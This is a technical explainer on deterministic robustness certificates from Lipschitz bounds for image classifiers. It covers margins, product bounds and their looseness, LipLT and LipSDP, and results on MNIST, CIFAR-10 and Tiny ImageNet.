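# Deterministic robustness bounds from Lipschitz regularisation and smooth layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

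## How a Lipschitz constant turns a margin into a guarantee

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of simple operations, or layers, whose parameters are tuned on labelled example images. Such networks can be very accurate on new images of the same kind, but in 2013 two research groups independently found that one can compute a slight change to an image, often too small to see, that changes a trained classifier's prediction. A small change to an input, chosen to alter the prediction, is called an adversarial perturbation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the field to these two findings and note that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so tests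 with random noise mostly miss them.

An attack is a program that searches for a change to the input that alters the classifier's prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write this as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the smallest change that makes some other class score at least as high as the predicted one. Solving this problem exactly for a neural network takes too much computation, so attacks use approximate methods. A successful attack proves that the smallest harmful change is no larger than the one it found, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a harmful change, because a better search might have found one.

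Many defences have looked sound against the attacks their inventors tried, only to fail against later ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises this history in an appendix. Of nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, and researchers broke all seven with attacks adapted to them. A later evaluation broke all thirteen defences it examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020.

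A certificate proves that, for a given image, no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction, whatever method an attacker uses. This claim is much easier to refute than an accuracy figure measured under attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a reported accuracy under attack already allows for some failures, so one more adversarial image does not contradict it, whereas a single counterexample inside the certified region disproves a certificate.

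Exact methods check the whole region around an image. For networks built on the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, this problem is NP-complete, and the computation required rises steeply with network size. The certificates described here need only one evaluation of the network and a bound on how fast its scores can vary, but they are cruder and may fail to certify an image that is safe.

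### Measuring changes and how networks amplify them

A guarantee against small changes to an image requires a measure of their size. If δ is the list of changes to all the pixel values, its l2 norm, written ‖δ‖, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the l2 norm is 0.5 and the l-infinity norm is 0.4. Both are p-norms, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines in general form.

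A limit on the l-infinity norm lets an attacker alter every pixel a little, while a limit on the l2 norm restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. For an image with d values, the l2 norm of a change can be up to √d times its l-infinity norm, or 28 times for a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels. An l2 guarantee therefore implies only a much smaller l-infinity guarantee, and useful l-infinity certificates need separate methods.

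The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖ for every input x and every δ.

The function y = 3x has Lipschitz constant 3. For a smooth function with a single output, L is the function's steepest slope. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and its l2 Lipschitz constant is the matrix's spectral norm, or largest singular value. This is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3, even though it shortens some vectors. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1.

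The Lipschitz constant of two composed functions is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the network, called the product bound. The true constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but any upper bound on it gives a valid certificate. A looser bound gives a smaller guarantee. An underestimate is unsafe because it could certify images whose predicted class an attacker can in fact change.

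### The certificate

The guarantee also depends on the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction stays the same as long as the margin is positive. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* how far an input can move before the prediction might change.

Suppose F returns the list of all scores and L bounds its Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm. Add a perturbation δ to the image. Let a be the resulting change in the score of the predicted class and b the change in the score of some rival. The whole list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖, and a and b are two entries of that movement, so

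a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

In the worst case the predicted class loses |a| while the rival gains |b|, and the gap between them closes by |a| + |b|. For a fixed value of a² + b² that sum is largest when the two are equal, and then it comes to √2 times the square root of a² + b². The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The same limit holds for every rival, so it holds for the margin too, and the margin stays positive whenever

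‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius, meaning that any smaller perturbation of this input provably leaves the prediction unchanged. The factor is √2 because L‖δ‖ bounds the change in the two scores jointly, in Euclidean norm. If each score could move by the full L‖δ‖, the denominator would be 2L.

If a classifier gives an image scores of 4, 3 and 1 for three classes, the margin is 4 − 3 = 1. With L = 2, the certified radius is 1 / (2√2), about 0.354. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers any change to a single pixel of up to 90 of the 255 steps between black and white. With the same scores and L = 1,000,000, the radius is about 0.0000007. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can record is one step in one pixel, or 1/255, about 0.0039. That is more than 5,000 times the radius, so the proof is still correct but covers no other image that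 such a file can store.

Such a bound is correct but vacuous, because it can certify almost no test image at any radius of interest. The figure of a million is plausible, since *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports product bounds on the order of ten million for ordinarily trained networks. Smaller networks do better, but their certified radii are still small. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small digit classifier in the usual way and obtained a median certified radius of 0.012, which covers a change of one intensity step in each of about nine pixels.

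The formula gives away something that one can often recover. It treats the score list as a whole, as if the two scores that matter could always move in opposite directions at the fastest rate L allows. In practice scores may rise and fall together, and a shared movement does no harm. The remedy is to bound each score difference directly. The pairwise Lipschitz constant of two classes is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between their scores. If the gap to a rival is g and the pairwise constant is K, that rival cannot catch up within a distance of g / K, and the certified radius is the smallest such ratio over all rivals:

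radius = minimum over rivals of (predicted score − rival's score) / (pairwise constant).

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, derive the certificate in this form and use it to train and test networks. With exact constants, it gives at least as large a radius as the first version, because a pairwise constant cannot exceed √2 · L. In the example above, suppose the difference between the first two scores has constant 0.5 and the difference between the first and third has constant 2.5. The ratios are 1 / 0.5 = 2 and 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, so the radius is 1.2 instead of 0.354. The third class now sets the radius instead of the runner-up because its score, though further behind, can catch up faster.

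Hein and Andriushchenko had already divided score differences by pairwise Lipschitz constants in 2017, in what they present as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. They used a local constant, the steepest slope of the score difference within a ball around the image rather than over all possible inputs. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the resulting radius equals the distance to the nearest decision boundary. For a neural network, the radius is a lower bound on that distance, and the gap depends largely on how tightly one can bound the constant.

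### Certificates that rest on sampling

The best-known alternative, randomised smoothing, reaches a guarantee by another route. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and build a second one from it. To label an image, the new classifier considers many copies of the image with random Gaussian noise of strength σ added, and returns the class that the original classifier gives most often. If the top class has probability p and the runner-up probability q under this noise, the prediction is constant within an l2 radius of

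(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 the radius is about 0.64. The theorem requires nothing of the original classifier, and this is why the method works for very large networks.

Randomised smoothing also imposes a known Lipschitz constant, using noise instead of constraints on the layers. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing makes each transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p) change at a rate of at most 1/σ, so the difference between two of them has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing that difference by 2/σ gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

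Nobody can compute p and q exactly for a neural network, so they have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual set-up, which uses 100,000 noisy copies of each image and has a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for that image. Over 10,000 test images, that allows for up to ten false certificates on average. A deterministic certificate holds with certainty, provided the bound on the Lipschitz constant is valid.

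A Lipschitz bound is also far quicker to compute than a randomised smoothing certificate. Leino and colleagues checked the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way in 0.4 seconds, while randomised smoothing took them 36,845 seconds, a little over ten hours. Smoothing certified more of the images, 64.2% against 58.4%, so someone who can accept a small chance of error and a long wait may reasonably prefer it.

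### Clean, PGD and certified accuracy

Papers in this field usually report three percentages for a network. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. PGD accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a standard attack called projected gradient descent. The attack takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and after each step it pulls the image back within the permitted distance of the original. Certified accuracy, also called verified-robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

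True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that no perturbation of the stated size can make it misclassify. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this figure because every image it counts is proven robust, and PGD accuracy is an upper bound because any image on which PGD succeeds is not robust. The true figure may well be below PGD accuracy, since, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, stronger attacks may exist that nobody has yet discovered.

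A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under a PGD attack, so a wider gap means more uncertainty. Fazlyab and colleagues list an ordinarily trained digit classifier with 99.0% clean accuracy, 45.4% PGD accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58. Its true robust accuracy could be anything from zero to 45.4%. Leino and colleagues trained a network of the same layout with their own method and reported 81.9% PGD accuracy and 62.8% certified accuracy, a gap of about 19 points. The gap can come from a loose certificate, a weak attack or both, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

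A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a 4 for a 9, a certificate at that image guarantees, in the words of Brau and colleagues, "only that it remains confidently wrong" nearby. A classifier that returns the same scores for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero and an unlimited certified radius, but on ten equally common classes it is right one time in ten. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only correct predictions, but it requires labels, which images lack when the network is in use.

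### Three datasets and their usual radii

Most of the evidence on Lipschitz certificates comes from small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, has many more classes than the other two and correspondingly lower accuracies. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. In the table, a step is 1/255 of a value's range, and the last column spreads the whole l2 budget evenly over the image.

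| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Usual l2 radius | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 1.58 | 14.4 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 36/255 (about 0.141) | 0.65 steps |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 36/255 (about 0.141) | 0.32 steps |

On MNIST, a perturbation of length 1.58 can turn two pixels from black to white and take a third 70% of the way, or change a hundred pixels by 40 steps each. The radius for the colour images is about eleven times smaller, which allows a change of 36 steps to a single colour value, 6 steps to each of 36 values, or one step to each of 1,296. A viewer would hardly notice most of these changes. In one respect, the same radius is less demanding on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because a perturbation of the same length has to cover four times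 as many values.

The l2 radii of 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for CIFAR-10 come from an attempt to match earlier work on the l-infinity norm. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) chose l2 balls with roughly the same volume as the l-infinity balls already in use, by multiplying the l-infinity radius by √(d/π). For MNIST, d = 784 and an l-infinity radius of 0.1 give 1.58. For CIFAR-10, an l-infinity radius of 2/255 gives 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. Counting all three colour values per pixel would have given about 63/255. Later authors kept both radii so that their results would be comparable. Leino and colleagues also report MNIST results at an l2 radius of 0.3, which is a much easier target.

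The MNIST radius of 1.58 is close to the limit of what any classifier could achieve. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is robust at radius r on two images and gives them different labels, the images must be more than 2r apart. Here 2r is 3.16, and *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reports that any two digits in the dataset are at least 3.24 apart. This leaves a little room for a classifier to be both correct and robust on every image.

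## Why the bounds are vacuous for ordinarily trained networks

An ordinarily trained network gets certified radii close to zero for two reasons. The product bound overstates the network's Lipschitz constant, often by several orders of magnitude. The constant itself is also large, because ordinary training fits the training images without limiting how fast the scores vary around them. A better calculation can remove the overstatement, but the constant would still be large.

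### Multiplying the layers

Take two layers, f followed by g, with Lipschitz constants Lip(f) and Lip(g). For any two inputs x and y,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ Lip(g) · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f) · ‖x − y‖.

The first inequality is the definition of g's constant, applied to the points f(x) and f(y), and the second is the definition of f's constant. Repeating the argument one layer at a time covers a network of any depth. If the network consists of K linear layers with ReLU between them, each ReLU contributes a factor of 1 and the bound is

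L ≤ ‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ · … · ‖WK‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of a weight matrix. Convolutions, which slide one small pattern of weights across the image, are linear layers too and have spectral norms of their own. Most layers also add a fixed number, the bias, to each of their outputs. A bias shifts the outputs for x and y equally, so it does not appear in the formula.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made this calculation for AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, one of the two papers that first reported adversarial perturbations. The five convolutional layers had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three remaining layers had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The product is about 790,000, even without the normalisation layers. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, later obtained about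 36 million for a copy of AlexNet with different weights.

Depth is the main reason the bounds are vacuous. The layers' Lipschitz constants are multiplied together, so ten layers with a constant of 2 give a bound of 1,024, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. Residual networks, or ResNets, add each block's input back to its output. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a block whose layers have a combined constant of 1 has a bound of 2, and sixteen such blocks contribute a factor of 65,536. Bounds on curvature grow with depth for a similar reason.

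Small errors in a single factor compound in the same way. Scaman and Virmaux use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid activation, but Luo and colleagues prove that it is exactly 1/4. In a network with five sigmoid layers, that correction alone lowers the bound by a factor of 1,024.

Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small bound rules out adversarial perturbations, but a large bound does not show that they exist.

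### Where the slack comes from

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* that the bound is exact for a single linear layer followed by its activation, for almost any choice of weights. The bound becomes loose when another linear layer follows. It equals the true Lipschitz constant only if every layer in turn stretches some change to the input by the maximum amount, but the change that one layer stretches most usually does not come out in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

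A network with two inputs shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Let W0 = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and let W1 = diag(0.1, 10), which does the opposite. Both matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. With ReLU between them, the network computes

W1 ReLU(W0 x) = (0.1 · ReLU(10·x₁), 10 · ReLU(0.1·x₂)) = (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)),

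because ReLU(c·x) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c. The true constant is 1. If one chains three such pairs, with ReLU between them, the network still computes the same function but the bound is a million.

Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much slack misalignment produces in wide layers. The overlap of two unit vectors is a sum of products, one per neuron. For random vectors in a high-dimensional space, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the vectors are almost perpendicular. A ReLU layer can increase the overlap by switching neurons off. If it switches off every neuron with a negative product, the overlap tends to 1/π, about 0.32, as the layer gets wider. So if each linear layer has one dominant direction, and these directions are unrelated, every activation layer in between inflates the bound by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them,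 which together inflate the bound by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. Real networks have less of this kind of slack, because training makes the layers' directions depend on one another and a layer usually stretches several directions strongly.

The diagonal example also shows that the bound depends on the choice of parameters, not only on the function they compute. With two identity matrices, the bound is 1. Multiplying the weights into the first neuron by 10 and the weights out of it by 0.1, and doing the reverse for the second neuron, leaves the function unchanged but raises the bound to 100. Kuang and colleagues use this rescaling to prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. Equivalent versions have the same training error, and ordinary training doesn't steer towards the one with the smaller bound.

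Kuang and colleagues connect this slack to the condition number of a matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. They consider a chain of square linear layers, without activations, that together leave every input unchanged. The chain's true Lipschitz constant is 1, and they prove that the product bound equals 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1. Both matrices in the diagonal example have condition number 100.

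Inactive neurons can make the bound wrong by an unlimited factor. Kuang and colleagues give the example

ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)).

The inner ReLU never returns a negative number, so the outer one never receives a positive number, and the output is zero for every x. The true constant is 0, but the product is 1000 × 1000, or a million. Detecting such cases requires knowing which values each neuron can receive, and computing those ranges exactly is intractable for large networks. Even the exact constant can overstate how sensitive the network is near the images to be certified. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(1000h) may be inactive on every training image but active on some unusual input. Its slope of 1000 then correctly counts towards the constant over all inputs, although it has no effect near the images to be certified.

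Biases affect the true Lipschitz constant because they determine which neurons are active at the same time, but they don't enter the product bound. Kuang and colleagues construct a network with one input, d ReLU neurons and one output. The input weights are all 1, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Each layer has spectral norm √d, so the product bound is d. For d = 100, the bound is therefore 100 whatever the biases are. With biases of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the neurons switch on one after another as the input rises, each cancels the slope of the previous one, and the true constant is 1. With biases that alternate between 1 and −1, fifty neurons whose output weights have the same sign switch on together, and the true constant is 50.

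If neighbouring neurons with sine activations have biases that differ by π, they cancel in pairs and the output never changes, yet the product equals the number of neurons. Any method that uses only the weights has the same weakness, including some that take far more computation than the product.

### How loose the bound is on trained networks

Kuang and colleagues chose these examples because the product bound is loose on them, and they say it is not always this loose. Measuring how loose it is on a trained network requires the true Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network is linear within each region of the input space where a fixed set of neurons is active, and its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope in any region. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the constant is NP-hard even for two linear layers with one ReLU layer between them,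 because a fast general method could also be used to maximise a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is known to be hard.

Researchers therefore use the steepest slope they can find as a lower bound on the true constant. Dividing the product bound by this slope gives an upper limit on how much the product bound overstates the constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks of increasing depth on MNIST and on artificial data with two input values. For the artificial data they used a grid search, which comes close to the true constant, and for MNIST a randomised search, which probably missed steeper slopes.

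| Layers | Two inputs: product bound | Two inputs: steepest slope found | Ratio | MNIST: product bound | MNIST: steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.6 | 5 | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 | 790 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 | 12,141 | 43.6 | 278 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 4,500,000 | 107.8 | about 42,000 |

When depth increases from four to ten layers, the product bound of the two-input networks grows almost 600-fold but their steepest slope grows only 2.6-fold, so nearly all of the bound's growth is slack.

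Larger networks give larger ratios. For an ordinarily trained Tiny ImageNet classifier, Leino and colleagues report a product bound of 22 million and a lower bound of about 360, a ratio of roughly 60,000. In the earlier measurements that Kuang and colleagues collect, the ratio ranges from about 100 to more than 10²⁰. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured a 50-layer ResNet on 200,000 ImageNet images and found upper and lower bounds about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, when the weights were random. Vision transformers have no finite product bound because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

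Khromov and Singh checked whether these large ratios arose because the search had missed steeper slopes. In an 18-layer ResNet, they measured the slope at a million blends of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes, and the typical slope rose by less than a factor of two. They also trained a small classifier on two-dimensional data, which let them sample the whole input region densely. The steepest slope among a million points was 144, compared with 136 at the training points alone and a product bound of 389. These results make it likely that the true constant near realistic images is close to the lower bound, at least for the networks they examined. A much steeper slope could still exist far from any image, and a global constant would have to cover it.

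A shallow network can have a fairly tight bound even without special training. Kuang and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier in the ordinary way, and its product bound was 187, which is 3.2 times its steepest slope of 59.

### The true constant is large as well

Even knowing the exact Lipschitz constant would help little in certifying that MNIST classifier. Certifying an image at the usual radius of 1.58 requires a margin of 1.58 · √2 · L, or about 420 for L = 187. The exact constant is at least 59, so the required margin would still be at least about 130. Kuang and colleagues reduced the product bound to 5.7 by penalising it during training.

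Without such a penalty, training makes networks more sensitive. Khromov and Singh tracked both bounds while training fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional counterpart of MNIST. With 256 neurons per hidden layer, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. The lower bound's growth matters more here because it means the function itself became steeper. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, treats training as a random process and includes a result on unbounded growth of the Lipschitz bound near convergence.

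Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, is part of the explanation. It keeps falling as the margins grow, so training can continue to enlarge the weights after the network classifies every training image correctly. Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with a squared-error objective, so cross-entropy can't be the full explanation. Growth alone also doesn't show that certified radii shrink. If all the scores double, the margin and the Lipschitz constant both double and the radius stays the same. The radius is small when the scores change fast relative to the margin, which happens where a decision boundary runs close to an image. In the two-dimensional experiment, the slopes were steepest near the boundaries, and the boundaries lay close to training points.

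Adding parameters does not always increase the Lipschitz bounds. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Both bounds rose until the networks had roughly enough parameters to fit the training set, then fell as width increased further. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same peak in the upper bound for convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10. A very wide network may therefore be smoother than a medium-sized one, but the product bound of a deep network remains far too large to be useful.

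Brau and colleagues compare two networks at a single CIFAR-10 image. The first, a 56-layer ResNet, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 when the image is moved towards the decision boundary. That is an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance, so any valid pairwise Lipschitz constant for the two classes must be at least that large. No correct certificate for this image can exceed 0.07, however good the estimate of the constant, and the usual radius for CIFAR-10 is twice that. The second network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1 by construction, and has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. Its margin there works out at only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but declines so slowly that the certified radius is more than three times the distance to the ResNet's actual boundary.

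Attacks on whole test sets support the same conclusion. Leino and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 85.7% of unperturbed test images correctly and 31.9% under a PGD attack at the usual radius. The product bound certified none of the images. PGD accuracy is an upper limit on certified accuracy, so even a method that computed the exact safe distance for each image could reach at most 31.9%. An exact global Lipschitz constant would probably achieve less, because the steepest slope anywhere would limit the radius at every image.

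Leino and colleagues trained a network to keep the plain product bound small, then used that bound to reach 58.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, their method reached 22.4% certified accuracy, while the ordinary network kept only 19.4% accuracy under attack. On both datasets, the crude bound certified more accuracy on the specially trained network than even an exact certificate could have on the ordinary one.

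## Computing tighter upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant

Training can only use an upper bound that is valid, quick to compute and differentiable. A search for the steepest slope gives only a lower bound, so Luo and colleagues use one only to check their formulas for activation functions. The bound must be quick to compute because training needs a new value after every weight update, and the MNIST training run of Fazlyab and colleagues makes about 59,000 updates. It must be differentiable so that the training program can calculate how each weight affects it, and so which weights to change. The product bound meets all three conditions but is loose. The methods below need more computation but give a smaller bound.

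### Power iteration

The product bound and most of its refinements are calculated from spectral norms. Fully decomposing a large weight matrix at every update would take too long, so training programs estimate its norm by power iteration. This method starts from a random vector x, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of x along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates and the length ‖Wx‖ gets close to the spectral norm. For the matrix that triples one coordinate and halves the other, starting with two equal coordinates gives an estimate of 2.15, and one round raises it to 2.999. The estimate approaches the true value of 3 from below, so stopping early understates the norm.

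A convolution can also be written as a matrix, but the matrix is very large. The first layer of Fazlyab and colleagues' MNIST network has 32 filters of 3 × 3 weights, or 288 weights in all, but its matrix would have 25,088 rows and 784 columns, almost 20 million entries. Power iteration can run without building the matrix. Multiplying by W is the layer's ordinary forward pass without the bias, and multiplying by Wᵀ is a transposed convolution, which deep-learning libraries provide.

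Weights change little between updates, so the vector from the last update is a good starting point for the next, and a few rounds are enough. Fazlyab and colleagues varied the number of rounds per update. On MNIST, certified accuracy rose from 57.9% with one round to 62.0% with ten. On CIFAR-10, it was 63.3% with one round, 64.2% with five and 63.8% with ten. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance.

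The same vectors supply the gradient. Let v be the unit vector that W stretches most and u the unit vector in the direction of Wv. The largest singular value is then

σ = uᵀWv = Σ uᵢ Wᵢⱼ vⱼ,

and its derivative with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is uᵢvⱼ. The vectors u and v also shift when the weight changes, but they already maximise uᵀWv, so a small shift has no first-order effect. In the two-coordinate example u and v are both (1, 0), and only the entry 3 has a nonzero derivative. Lowering the other entry would not reduce the norm. If two singular values tie for the largest, the gradient isn't unique, and the program follows whichever direction the iteration has found. For the product bound, the chain rule multiplies each layer's gradient by the norms of all the other layers.

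### The loop transformation

The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU's slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so it would be the same for the absolute-value function, whose slope is −1 or 1. ReLU's slope is also never negative, and LipLT, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, uses this through a loop transformation, a technique from control theory.

Suppose the slope of an activation φ always lies between α and β. For ReLU these are 0 and 1. LipLT subtracts a straight line with the mean slope, which leaves

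ψ(z) = φ(z) − ((α + β)/2) · z.

The slope of ψ lies between −(β − α)/2 and (β − α)/2, so its Lipschitz constant is at most (β − α)/2. For ReLU, ψ(z) is |z|/2, with constant 1/2 instead of 1. The straight line that was subtracted has to go back in, but it is linear, so it merges with the weight matrices on either side:

W1 φ(W0 x) = ((α + β)/2) · W1W0 x + W1 ψ(W0 x).

Bounding the two terms separately gives the one-layer formula

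L ≤ ((α + β)/2) · ‖W1W0‖ + ((β − α)/2) · ‖W1‖ · ‖W0‖.

For ReLU, this is the average of ‖W1W0‖ and ‖W1‖ · ‖W0‖. Since ‖W1W0‖ ≤ ‖W1‖ · ‖W0‖, the average is never larger than the product bound. Fazlyab and colleagues also prove that no other choice of line gives a smaller bound for a layer of this form.

In the diagonal example, W0 = diag(10, 0.1) and W1 = diag(0.1, 10). Their product W1W0 is the identity matrix, which has norm 1, so LipLT gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 100 = 50.5. The product bound is 100 and the true constant is 1. LipLT's first term accounts exactly for the cancellation between the layers, but its second term ignores it by multiplying the two layers' norms.

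Residual blocks can gain more. For a block Hx + Gφ(Wx), the LipLT bound is

‖H + ((α + β)/2) · GW‖ + ((β − α)/2) · ‖G‖ · ‖W‖.

The one-dimensional block x − ReLU(x) returns x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Adding the Lipschitz constants of its two parts gives an upper bound of 2. LipLT gives |1 − ½| + ½ = 1, which is exact.

For a deeper network, LipLT works through the layers in order. Let m_k bound the Lipschitz constant from the image to the output of linear layer k. In a plain ReLU network the first three values are

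m₀ = ‖W0‖

m₁ = ½ ‖W1W0‖ + ½ ‖W1‖ · m₀

m₂ = ¼ ‖W2W1W0‖ + ¼ ‖W2W1‖ · m₀ + ½ ‖W2‖ · m₁.

The first term in each line follows the straight-line parts all the way from the image. Every other term starts at one of the leftover functions ψ, whose input has a bound from an earlier line, and follows the straight-line parts from there. With s = (α + β)/2 and r = (β − α)/2, the general rule is

m_k = sᵏ ‖W_k ⋯ W0‖ + r · Σ sᵏ⁻ⁱ ‖W_k ⋯ W_i‖ · m_(i−1), summed over i from 1 to k.

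When this sum is expanded, one term is always the product bound divided by 2 once for each ReLU layer, and no other term is negative. LipLT can therefore improve on the product bound by at most a factor of 2 per ReLU layer. The chain of three diagonal pairs has five ReLU layers, so the recursion can reduce its product bound of 1,000,000 to no less than 1,000,000 / 2^5 = 31,250. It gives about 34,100.

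For an eight-layer network, LipLT requires 36 matrix norms and the product bound requires 8. Power iteration computes the norm of a product such as W2W1W0 by passing a vector forward through the three layers and back, without multiplying the matrices together. Fazlyab and colleagues send the vectors for all the norms through each layer as one batch, so the running time on a GPU grows only linearly with depth.

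### Semidefinite programming

LipLT still bounds each leftover term with a product of norms. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey et al., 2019) proposed LipSDP, which avoids this by analysing all the neurons together.

LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant by proving that the squared length of the change in a network's output is at most ρ times the squared length of the change in its input, which makes √ρ a valid bound. The proof uses one inequality per ReLU neuron. If the neuron's input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number, called a multiplier, and adds them up. Checking whether the sum implies the claim for every possible set of changes amounts to a test on the eigenvalues of one large matrix. Finding the multipliers that give the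 smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which reliable solvers exist.

The diagonal example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the first coordinate of the input changes by d and the first neuron's output by z. The neuron's input changes by 10d, so z(10d − z) ≥ 0, and the network's first output changes by 0.1z. Adding 0.02 times the non-negative quantity to the squared output change gives

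(0.1z)² ≤ (0.1z)² + 0.02 · z(10d − z) = d² − (d − 0.1z)² ≤ d².

The output therefore changes by no more than the input does. The same argument applies to the second neuron with 200 in place of 0.02, and the bound for the whole network is exactly 1.

The two multipliers differ by a factor of 10,000. A version of LipSDP that needs less computation uses a single multiplier for all the neurons in a layer, but its tightest bound in this example is 50.005, hardly better than LipLT's. Almost all of the gain comes from treating the neurons individually. Deeper networks bring a further gain because the same set of changes has to satisfy the inequalities of every layer at once.

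The matrix has a row for every input value and every hidden neuron. For Fazlyab and colleagues' MNIST network, this gives about 48,800 rows and more than two billion entries, although most are zero. Solving such a problem even once is hard, and training would require solving it at every update. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, timed LipSDP on much smaller networks with random weights and 60 neurons per layer. LipSDP took 28 seconds for 10 layers and 417 seconds for 25. They describe the growth as exponential in depth, though these two timings fit a cubic increase.

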